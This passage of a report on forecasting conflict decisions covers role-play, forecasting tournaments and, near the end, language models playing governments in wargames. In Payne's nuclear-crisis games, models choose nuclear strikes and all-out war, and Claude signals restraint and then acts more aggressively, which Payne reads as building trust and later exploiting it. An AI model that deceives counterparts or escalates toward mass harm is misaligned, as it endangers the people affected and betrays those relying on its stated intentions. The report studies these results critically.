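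Armstrong dropped the Panalba case after seeing the results, which can bias a comparison, but before he had those results he had already listed it separately, as a case without interaction, in *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001). Simulated interaction leads by a wide margin with or without Panalba, but game theorists outperform students only if it is included.

### Eight conflicts

Paul Goodwin and a group including the economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth suggested in published commentaries on the 2002 results that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three disputes similar to ones that game theorists had tried to predict. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for these and the earlier five.

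| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' sit-in for state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover (new) | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| British Steel's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance (new) | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
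| Iraq and Syria's water dispute (new) | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

A working-paper version, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), reported an average accuracy of 32% for the students. Game theorists with more experience were no more accurate than those with less. These results would have surprised most people. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected the forecasts to be, the median answers were 30% for unaided novices, 40% for simulated interaction and 50% for game theorists.

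Running several simulations of the same conflict improved accuracy further. The most common simulated decision matched the actual one in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three. Repeated simulations can also provide a probability. If four out of five role-plays end in a strike, Armstrong would put the chance of a strike at 80%.

### Iraq and Syria, 1975

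Of the eight conflicts, only the water dispute was between states. In 1975 Syria began to fill the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, reducing the flow to Iraq, which depended almost completely on the river for water. The two governments massed troops on their border, and Saudi Arabia called them together to try to mediate. Participants could predict that Iraq would declare war, that Iraq would bomb the dam, or that Syria would release more water, which is what happened.

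Nine of the ten role-playing simulations ended peacefully, as the real crisis did, and six of the eight game theorists predicted this outcome. One more correct answer would have raised the game theorists' score to 88%, so this case provides almost no evidence about which method is better. Someone who predicts peace in every crisis would also have been right, because only one of the three options was peaceful. Researchers would have to test role-players on several crises, including some that ended in war, to find out whether they can recognize a dangerous one.

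### Why acting out a conflict might help

Armstrong argues that conflicts are hard to predict because each side keeps reacting to the other. An expert reasoning through a negotiation has to guess the first offer, the response to it, and every move after that. If she has an 80% chance of guessing each of four moves correctly, she will get the whole sequence right only 41% of the time. A role-player only has to respond to what the other side has just done.

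People also decide differently when they have a role and act in a group. Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do about Panalba as individuals, and only 2% said they would keep selling the drug and fight the regulators. In another researcher's experiment, 44 people imagined being board members who had to send in a vote for a meeting they couldn't attend, and 39% voted to withdraw the drug. But when people met and played the board, no group withdrew it. In Armstrong's sessions, 76% of the 83 boards chose to keep selling and fight, as Upjohn did.

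Armstrong tested whether role-players did better simply because they knew more about the parties. He gave the role descriptions to 48 pairs of students and asked them to discuss two of the conflicts from the decision makers' perspective. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of students who had not seen the descriptions.

*Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) asked 27 naval postgraduate students, as experts, and 103 undergraduates, as novices, to predict what happened in nine conflicts by thinking about how each party would see the situation. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for chance. Predictions from simulated interactions of the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. The result casts doubt on advisers' frequent recommendation that governments consider the adversary's point of view.

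Some support comes from outside this research group. According to AB Magazine's *A matter of perspective*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues ran 25 experiments on 2,816 Americans and Israelis and never found that imagining another person's perspective led to more accurate judgments. However, participants were judging thoughts, feelings and preferences, not decisions in a conflict.

Role-playing may lose its advantage when there are many parties. Students at Washington and Lee University have held mock conventions since 1908 to predict whom a US party will nominate for president. Armstrong found that from 1936 to 1984 they were right eight times out of 12, the same as the opinion polls. If this holds for other negotiations, role-playing is best suited to two-sided confrontations, where simple averages of the parties' positions are least reliable.

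### Objections to the experiments

Eight conflicts is a small sample, however many people forecast each one. Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by chance only about once in 256 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the lead in these cases. But three of the conflicts were employment disputes, one was a protest by artists, and three were business decisions, such as whether a supermarket chain would sell refrigerators. The stakes in these conflicts differ from those a government faces when deciding whether to fight.

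The researchers may also have picked conflicts because the outcomes were surprising, which Armstrong warned could make experts look bad. Unaided students did much worse than chance on the artists' sit-in and the supermarket plan, which suggests that this happened. Without those two cases, the averages are 65% for simulated interaction, 37% for game theorists and 38% for students, so surprising cases do not explain most of the gap.

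Green looked for this bias by comparing the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Simulated interaction reduced the error rate by about the same amount in both groups (49% and 45%). This is only partly reassuring, because all eight conflicts were selected in the same way.

The more serious objection is that the experiments tested game theorists rather than game theory. The participants spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict, and there is no sign that any of them built a formal model. In the 2002 study, Green asked five economics students to read the game theorists' explanations of how they had made their forecasts and rate, from 0 to 10, how much they had applied game theory. The average rating was 2.2. Some experts had refused to take part because they did not think their field could predict real decisions, and four said they had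 too little information.

Green replied that he had defined game theory as what game theorists do when faced with a practical forecasting problem. He had told them what he was testing, and they were free to build models if they thought it would help. That is a fair answer for someone deciding whether to ask a game theorist for advice, but the experiments did not test the Predictioneer's Game or the expected utility model, which need estimates of capability and salience that nobody collected for these conflicts. Green later acknowledged that settling the matter would take a study that required game theorists to provide models.

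Recognition of the cases seems to have been a minor problem. Green asked participants whether they knew the real conflict and excluded forecasts from those who identified it. In the 2002 study, one game theorist recognized the artists' sit-in. One role-player recognized the steel case but did not remember the decision or discuss the case with her group. Nobody recognized any of the three conflicts added in 2005.

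Hindsight could still have biased the materials. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list of options after they knew the outcome, which may have led them to emphasize the facts that produced it. The exceptions were the football and nurses' disputes, on which simulated interaction also did best, averaging 71% against 40% for game theorists.

The football dispute shows how much the scoring can matter. In the 2002 study, 88% of the game theorists predicted a strike, but Green counted only 29% as correct because the others got its length wrong. Armstrong describes the role-players' 60% as the share of sessions that led to a strike, but doesn't mention its length. If he meant a strike of any length, the game theorists predicted it better than the role-players. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* published Armstrong's own forecast of a strike in July 1982, before the players walked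 out.

The parties' decisions did not always fit the options either. Green asked five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. For three conflicts, including the water dispute, most of the raters thought no option fully matched what had happened. Forecasts from simulated interactions had an average usefulness rating of 6.6, and those from game theorists averaged 4.3, barely above the 4.1 for random choices.

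Green replied to the commentaries in *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green, 2002), maintaining that the concerns did not threaten his conclusion. Armstrong agreed, arguing that the design had favored the game theorists because they had volunteered and had their reputations at stake. But Armstrong was not a neutral commentator, since he had supplied much of the data and, with the editor's permission, had told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong also called for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the study. He and Green ran the later tests of role thinking themselves, so the case for simulated interaction still rests largely on the work of two researchers who recommend it.

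### Structured analogies

Experts who can't organize a role-play can use structured analogies instead. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one was, and say which of the possible decisions its outcome matched. An expert on the water dispute might list earlier quarrels over rivers. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers, so that the experts could not disregard what their own analogies implied.

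On eight conflicts, these forecasts were correct 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgment. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one. In a later article for political and military leaders, *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*, Armstrong gave the 60% as if it were the result for the whole method. The 46% figure is the better guide for a crisis, because few advisers have direct experience of anything like a confrontation between nuclear powers.

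### From students to language models

Language models can now play opposing governments and repeat a crisis hundreds of times at little cost. The results for simulated interaction are a good reason to test whether this produces accurate forecasts, but they are not evidence that it does, because the role-players were people who had to deal with each other in person. People who only imagined the parties' views did little better than chance, and a model that writes the lines for both sides may be doing something closer to that kind of imagining.

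Such a test would need new conflicts, because Green put his descriptions online and published the outcomes, and both may be in a model's training data. Whoever writes the roles, for students or for a model, also has to describe what each side wants. In a real crisis, the adviser may not know what the adversary wants, and a mistake in the role description would affect every session.

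## Forecasting tournaments with human forecasters

Green's participants predicted the outcomes of conflicts that were already over. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who questioned the CIA's 90% figure, instead asked experts questions about the future, such as whether a multiethnic state would hold together or two countries would go to war. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and published the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*.

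### What Tetlock found about experts

The experts in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* predicted better than undergraduates, but they struggled to outperform people from other fields who answered the same questions, or a simple rule that projected past rates of change in leaders, policies and economic indicators. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports these results and disputes some reviewers' conclusion that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. It also says that the book had no data on whether forecasts more than five years ahead are futile.

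The most accurate experts were those Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many ideas and tolerated doubt. Those he called hedgehogs, who wanted definite answers, did worse and were especially likely to be overconfident in their long-range forecasts within their own specialty. This should worry a leader who relies on a very confident regional expert.

Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, and they had nothing to gain or lose from their forecasts. His results therefore show how well experts usually predict, but they might predict better with their reputations at stake.

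Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further into the future, and it fell faster on some subjects than on others. The long-range paper scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would become declared nuclear powers, and which borders would change, within 5, 10 or 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The result is tentative because the samples were small and the researchers call their probability scale flawed. It also concerns changes that take governments years, whereas a leader in a crisis may have to predict a decision that an adversary can make overnight.

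### How the intelligence agencies' tournament worked

In 2011 IARPA started a four-year tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), to find out how accurate forecasters could become. Five research groups recruited their own forecasters and competed to give the best probabilities on questions that the intelligence agencies chose. Topics ranged from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

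*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament, in which 199 questions closed. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked. The researchers averaged each forecaster's Brier scores over days and questions.

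This scoring rewards people who are right early. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. On the project's 0-to-2 scale, a forecaster who says 30% for 60 days and 80% for the last 40 scores 0.62, while one who says 80% throughout scores 0.08.

The project began with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Those who answered enough questions earned $150 in the first year, however accurate they were. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to join teams that shared news and criticized each other's reasoning online, or to trade in prediction markets. Some also took a 45-minute course that taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened before.

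The table gives average second-year scores for questions open for at least a month. A forecaster who always said 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.50.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
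| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone did little better than someone who said 50% every time. The superforecasters, who were the top 2% from the first year, worked together in five teams of 12. They were about as accurate in the first week as the untrained people working alone were in the final week, so their skill made up for at least three weeks of missing news. People chose which questions to answer, which affects these averages, but the superforecasters still led by a wide margin after the researchers adjusted for differences between questions.

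The top 2% of forecasters did not slip back toward the average in the second year, as they would have if they had merely been lucky. It is less clear how much of their lead was due to individual skill, because they also had an elite title and talented teammates, and the researchers left no similar group of top performers in ordinary teams for comparison. Mellers and colleagues analyzed 743 participants and found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy.

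### Pooling the forecasts

Tetlock and colleagues attribute gains of roughly 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having people work in teams or markets. By far the largest gain, 35% over a plain average, came from the statistical methods used to combine the forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, "10% better" in these comparisons seems to mean a 10% lower Brier score.

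The project's algorithms gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the average away from 50%, a step known as extremizing. One common formula replaces a probability *f* with

*f*ᵃ ÷ (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

where *a* is greater than 1. With an *a* of 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

Extremizing can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone who had both pieces should say 84%, but the plain average is 70%. If the two had read the same newspaper article, however, 70% would be correct, and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident. This could be a problem in a crisis, when most outsiders rely on the same few leaks and official statements.

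The project's best pooled forecasts beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60% and beat the other research groups by 40%. They were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That rate includes the last days before a question closed, when the answer was often fairly clear, so it is less impressive than it sounds.

### Did the winners beat analysts with classified information?

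In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. Many people have since repeated the claim, and fp21's review states that access to classified information did not affect accuracy.

The main evidence is a comparison by Seth Goldstein, who managed ACE at IARPA, and colleagues between the Good Judgment Project and the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market, where analysts bet on many of the same questions. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. That method pooled superforecasters with ordinary participants, and they acknowledge that nobody compared the market with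 superforecasters alone.

The comparison also did not separate the effect of who was forecasting from the effect of how their forecasts were combined. The research consultancy Arb (2022) points out in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' classified market, while a plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse. AI Impacts quotes Tetlock as saying that the project beat the classified market by 25 or 30%, about the same margin by which superforecasters beat the project's own market. If so, the two markets were about equally accurate, which is consistent with Arb's point.

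Arb adds that trading on the classified market was apparently light, which makes prices less reliable. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it. The analysts may also have been betting on questions outside their own subjects. One reader of Arb's review noted that a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the ruble.

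ACE therefore provides good evidence that weighting and extremizing can improve a forecast, but poor evidence that classified information doesn't help. To test that, researchers would have to pool the forecasts made with and without classified information in the same way. A later contest compared superforecasters with subject experts, though not with intelligence analysts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

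*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) tested the classified market against the agencies' written reports. Experienced analysts translated the wording of 99 forecasts from 41 reports into probabilities, and the market was more accurate than these translated forecasts. But the same analysts had also given their own forecasts, and *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), by the Canadian defense researcher David Mandel, showed that these were as accurate as the market's. Analysts who forecast well themselves also produced the most accurate translations, so the result may reflect the analysts' skill more than the accuracy of the reports.

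### A government office that kept score

Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US agencies do not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates. One Canadian office put numbers on its forecasts, which made such a check possible. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In one, the analysts gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged the outcomes.

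In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that did not. Their Brier score was 0.074 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting the overall frequency of events. When one predicted event happened and another did not, the analysts had given the first a higher probability about 97% of the time for forecasts that the researchers rated as easier, and 91% of the time for those rated as harder.

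The forecasts were mainly too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100% made them much better calibrated. But they tested this correction on the same data they fitted it to, and they warn other agencies against copying it. A leader would also have good reason to reject the correction, because it would turn a 10% chance of war into zero.

The Canadian forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, while those of Tetlock's best experts explained about 20%. These figures don't show that the analysts were nearly four times as good, because they chose what to predict, while Tetlock chose the questions for his experts. Many of the analysts' forecasts may also have come true because nothing changed. For example, they were almost certain that distrust would keep a country and an armed group or faction from forming a stronger alliance. A rule that always predicted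 no change might have scored far better than 0.24, but the researchers did not test one.

The follow-up paper *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined whether the topics were too easy. It translated 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and again found very good accuracy. The reports' key judgments, which mattered most to readers, were as accurate as the rest. This makes it less likely that the analysts achieved their record by padding the reports with safe predictions.

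### Predicting an attack

These averages combine questions about attacks and treaties with questions about elections and prices, so they don't show how well people predict what a government will do in a confrontation. Failing to predict a war barely changes such an average. Suppose two forecasters do equally well on 198 questions, but on the 199th, one gives a 10% chance and the other a 60% chance of an attack that then happens. On the 0-to-1 scale, they score 0.81 and 0.16 on that question, but their overall averages differ by only 0.003.

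A short deadline can also make a danger look small. If the chance of an attack is 5% each month, and the months are independent, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up. Two advisers who agree on the risk may therefore seem to disagree if one says an attack is unlikely this month and the other says there is nearly an even chance of one this year.

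Forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine varied widely before it began on February 24, 2022. News coverage has credited users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, with predicting the date two weeks ahead. One forecasting firm put the chance of an invasion below 5%. According to the GDELT Project's *The Mismatch Between Conflict Forecasts & The Needs Of Policymakers*, the firm later presented this as a success because it had said that an invasion was possible.

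An invasion doesn't prove that a forecast giving it a 5% chance was wrong. To judge a firm's accuracy, clients would also need to see its other forecasts, but according to the GDELT Project, few firms will share a complete list.

The success of the Metaculus users is also hard to interpret. The US government had been warning publicly of an invasion since late 2021, partly by releasing secret intelligence, and on February 11 the national security adviser said it could begin any day. Ukraine's leaders played down the danger, and French intelligence thought an invasion unlikely. The Metaculus users may therefore have been good at deciding whom to believe, which is a useful skill but is different from independently judging Vladimir Putin's intentions. But Moscow's main stock index fell by about a third on the day of the invasion, so many investors had not expected an attack on that scale.

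Bettors gave little warning before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas in January 2026. Someone using a new account on Polymarket, a betting site, had bet roughly $32,000 that he would lose power by the end of the month, and won more than $400,000. A payoff that large means the market odds were below 10%. The timing raised suspicions that the bettor knew about the raid. fp21 warns that public markets with large stakes invite both insider trading and price manipulation. Insider bets might make a market more accurate, but a government planning a surprise attack will try to prevent them and could also place misleading bets.

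Governments can mislead forecasters more simply, through public announcements. On June 19, 2025, the White House said that President Trump would decide within two weeks whether to attack Iran. US bombers struck two days later. A forecaster who responded to the announcement by lowering the odds of an attack that weekend would have been wrong, even though the response was sensible.

### What the probabilities leave out

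A president can't tell from a 60% chance of attack whether the adversary is frightened or ambitious. A concession might calm a frightened government and encourage an ambitious one, so two presidents who trust the same forecast could reasonably do opposite things. Tournament organizers mostly avoid questions about motives, and the Canadian study had the same gap. Of the 3,881 judgments in the reports, 25% were explanations of why something had happened and 15% were predictions that depended on something else happening first. Mandel and Barnes scored neither kind. They also excluded forecasts with vague wording or unclear outcomes, which left 39% of the judgments.

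A condition attached to a forecast can also protect the forecaster. During Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, an organization gave a 100% chance that Russia would still hold at least a tenth of Ukraine four months later, but said it would revise the forecast if Ukraine made a major breakthrough. The GDELT Project objected that policymakers want the chance of a breakthrough included in the forecast. Russia kept more than a tenth of the country, but if it had not, the organization could have used the condition as an excuse.

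### What became of the government tournaments

ACE ended in 2015, and crowd forecasting did not become a routine part of US intelligence analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* later recommended that an incoming administration have the Office of the Director of National Intelligence resume crowd forecasting to complement analysts' work. Even if crowd forecasting had become routine, officials might not have used the forecasts. fp21 describes an experiment in which people with national security experience were more likely than others to ignore an algorithm's advice, and were less accurate as a result.

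The public forecasting program Foretell began at Georgetown University, moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER, and then went to the think tank RAND. Several thousand analysts, experts and members of the public took part. In May 2025, RAND hoped to make it the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). By August 2026, RAND had ended the program and shut down the platform, leaving an archive of the questions and the forecasters' accuracy rankings.

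## Language models playing governments, compared with people

Researchers have language models play governments to try to generate the moves that might lead to an attack. A crowd of forecasters can put the chance of an attack at 20% without describing any of those moves.

### How a simulation works

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes one of the most detailed simulations so far. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers.

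Each model first received a role prompt, a written instruction about whom to play. President Alpha was young, Harvard-educated and cautious but anxious not to look weak. He had more nuclear weapons than his rival but far fewer army divisions. Premier Beta was unpredictable and more willing to take risks. A scenario then described the dispute. In one of the seven scenarios, the two states competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after 15 turns would get all of them.

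Payne gave the models a menu of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital. Each action had a value, such as −95 for surrender, 3 for a diplomatic protest, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw only the descriptions, not the values. A menu makes the results easy to count but limits the models to moves the researcher thought of.

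A language model doesn't store earlier turns on its own, so the program has to include a history of them in each new prompt. The prompts for Payne's models listed what the rival had announced and done in the last five turns, along with a longer record of its worst surprises. Both sides chose at the same time, a formula calculated their gains and losses, and the next turn began.

Most researchers who run simulations with language models playing governments measure how the models behave, not whether they predict what real governments would do. A model's decision to seize an island while playing Russia is evidence about Russia only if the model's choices have matched Russia's before. Researchers have made a few comparisons with historical crises, but they have mostly compared the models with each other, with theory or with human players.

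### The first experiments

Early studies raised concerns about escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models play eight countries over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models in both studies are several generations old.

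### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne ran 21 games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. At least one side engaged in nuclear signaling, such as putting nuclear forces on alert, in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%.

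The figure for tactical use includes every game in which a model chose an action worth 450 or more. Two of those actions are threats, one of which is targeting the rival's cities and demanding surrender (850). Payne notes that such threats came before any nuclear strike three times, so the share of games with a strike may be somewhat lower than 95%.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a random accident in the game turned it into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground, even when it was losing.

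The game's rules partly explain these results. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that got far enough ahead won. Threats against cities earned full credit only after one side had crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, which made crossing it more attractive. Deaths did not count toward winning or losing. Payne found that rivals scaled back after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, but under this scoring, backing down usually meant losing territory. An official who concluded from this finding that nuclear threats don't work on real governments would be relying heavily on Payne's scoring formula.

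Some of the scenarios also encouraged nuclear use directly. In one, Payne told the models that their opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action." In another, he told them that defeat would mean the end of their government and that they had to consider all options.

### What the models announced, did and predicted

Each turn, the models announced an intention (the signal) and then chose an action, which could differ from the signal. They also predicted their rival's next action. The table summarizes the results, with distances in points on Payne's scale.

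| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal (within 50 points) | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Action went further than the signal | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
| Action fell short of the signal | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Mean absolute error in predicting the rival | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Predictions within 50 points | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Predictions at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |

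Claude's signals were least reliable when the stakes were high. When it chose an action below 200, the action matched the signal 84% of the time. When it chose one between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust early and exploiting it later.

The scale probably exaggerates the pattern. At the bottom, a model could announce a diplomatic protest, send troops across the border and still count as matching its signal, because the two actions are within 50 points of each other. Between 250 and 950, each step is worth at least 100 points, so any departure counts as a mismatch. Sorting the turns by the action taken has a similar effect, because a model that has just done something extreme is unlikely to have announced something even more extreme.

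The predictions are the part of the study most like an adviser's task, although the rival was another language model. Their accuracy is hard to judge. An error of 85 points is roughly the distance between a diplomatic protest and air strikes deep inside the rival's territory, but near the top of the ladder it is smaller than most single steps. Payne also gives no baseline, such as predicting that the rival will repeat its last move.

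Some models also faced more predictable rivals than others. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling (125). That game supplied about 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 predictions, and few of them can have been far wrong. Its average error against the other two models was therefore probably higher than 97.

Some of the worst predictions came when a deadline was close. In one 12-turn game, Claude was near victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude wrote that this was a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was cracking. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would conduct a nuclear test, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won. Gemini similarly underestimated GPT-5.2 twice just before all-out nuclear war, although accidents had made GPT-5.2's attacks worse than it intended.

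GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from other differences between the scenarios, two of which encouraged nuclear use. Still, a forecaster who relies on an adversary's past restraint could similarly misjudge a real government that is running out of time.

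### Models and students making the same choices

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in four exercises that instructors had designed for graduate students at US universities. Three were about international tensions in the Arctic, in the Middle East, and between the United States, China and Taiwan. The fourth was about a wildfire in the United States.

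Each group of students played one government or organization. In each round, the group made one economic, one security and one political choice, with three to six options for each. The researchers gave six models the same background material and options, and counted how often a model picked the same option as the students.

| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
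| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Random choices would agree with the students 17% to 33% of the time, depending on the number of options. The best models did clearly better than that in the first round, but no model did in the second.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that the models and the students began with similar rules of thumb and then adapted differently as the situation became more complex. A simpler explanation is that only the students learned the results of the first round, which they heard and discussed before making their second set of choices. In the published prompt, the researchers ask a model for both rounds in a single answer, so the model had to choose its second moves without those results.

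The two rounds also covered different exercises. The wildfire exercise, on which models and students agreed most, had only one round, so it accounted for 18 of the 63 choices in the first round and none of the 45 in the second. If Gemini had matched the students on all 18, its agreement on the other first-round choices would have been about 36%, barely higher than its 33% in the second round. Gemini probably didn't match them on all 18, but some of the decline in its agreement must come from the change in exercises.

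Even perfect agreement between the models and the students would have been hard to interpret. Judging by the number of choices, only one group of students seems to have played each part, so we don't know how often a second group would have agreed with the first. If two groups of students would agree only 50% of the time, the best models already matched the students as well as other students would. Nobody has shown, either, that these students make the choices that the governments they played would make.

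The setup also differed from a role-play in that a single model chose for every government, and the prompt described it as a think-tank analyst, not as a leader. This is closer to role thinking, which barely beat chance in Green and Armstrong's tests, than to Green's more successful simulated interactions.

The models' explanations were very different in tone from those in Payne's games. Between 34% and 38% of the models' explanations were mainly about stability and avoiding escalation, and few were openly adversarial. Another language model classified them, though people checked a sample. Both studies used version 5.2 of OpenAI's model, so the contrast is hard to attribute to the model alone.

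### A Russia played by ChatGPT

In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in an invented conflict. Fifteen defense attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played NATO, and an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT played Russia. Wolfe calls it ChatGPT 4.0, and it was already an old model at the time.

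The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The institute's prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, giving the most to Vladimir Putin's regime. It also penalized escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council and stopped exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. The attachés recognized this style of pressure from real Russian conduct, and it divided them. Some wanted to keep pushing, while others feared a public relations defeat.

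The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the model coherent but too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything that looked emotional or out of proportion. The experts expected more risk-taking by the leader, more suspicion of Western motives and more sensitivity to humiliation. They also noted that the model's Russia carried out every complicated plan smoothly, with none of the supply problems, corruption or false reports from subordinates that occur in a real state.

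The model also made factual errors. It based a "safety zone" around the platform on a maritime treaty that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, does not provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

Wolfe attributes much of the caution to the penalty for escalation, and the missing psychology to a prompt that described Russia as a set of institutions and did not profile its leader. That seems right, but adding a profile would not necessarily make the model more accurate. To write one, the institute would have to decide how easily Putin feels humiliated and how he responds, which is much of what an adviser would want the simulation to predict.

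The model sometimes seemed to apply pressure regardless of what NATO did, which is more damaging for anyone who wants to compare policies. An official might use such a game to find out whether Russia would respond better to a concession or to a show of force. Even if the model's moves look like Russia's, the game can't be used for this if those moves hardly depend on what NATO does.

The verdict also depends on whether the behavior seemed plausible. The institute played a single game and had no human team playing Russia for comparison. Experts can recognize familiar Russian behavior, but they may reject a surprising move that the Kremlin would make. Wolfe acknowledges that the accuracy of such behavior is inherently difficult to check.

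### Where the escalation comes from

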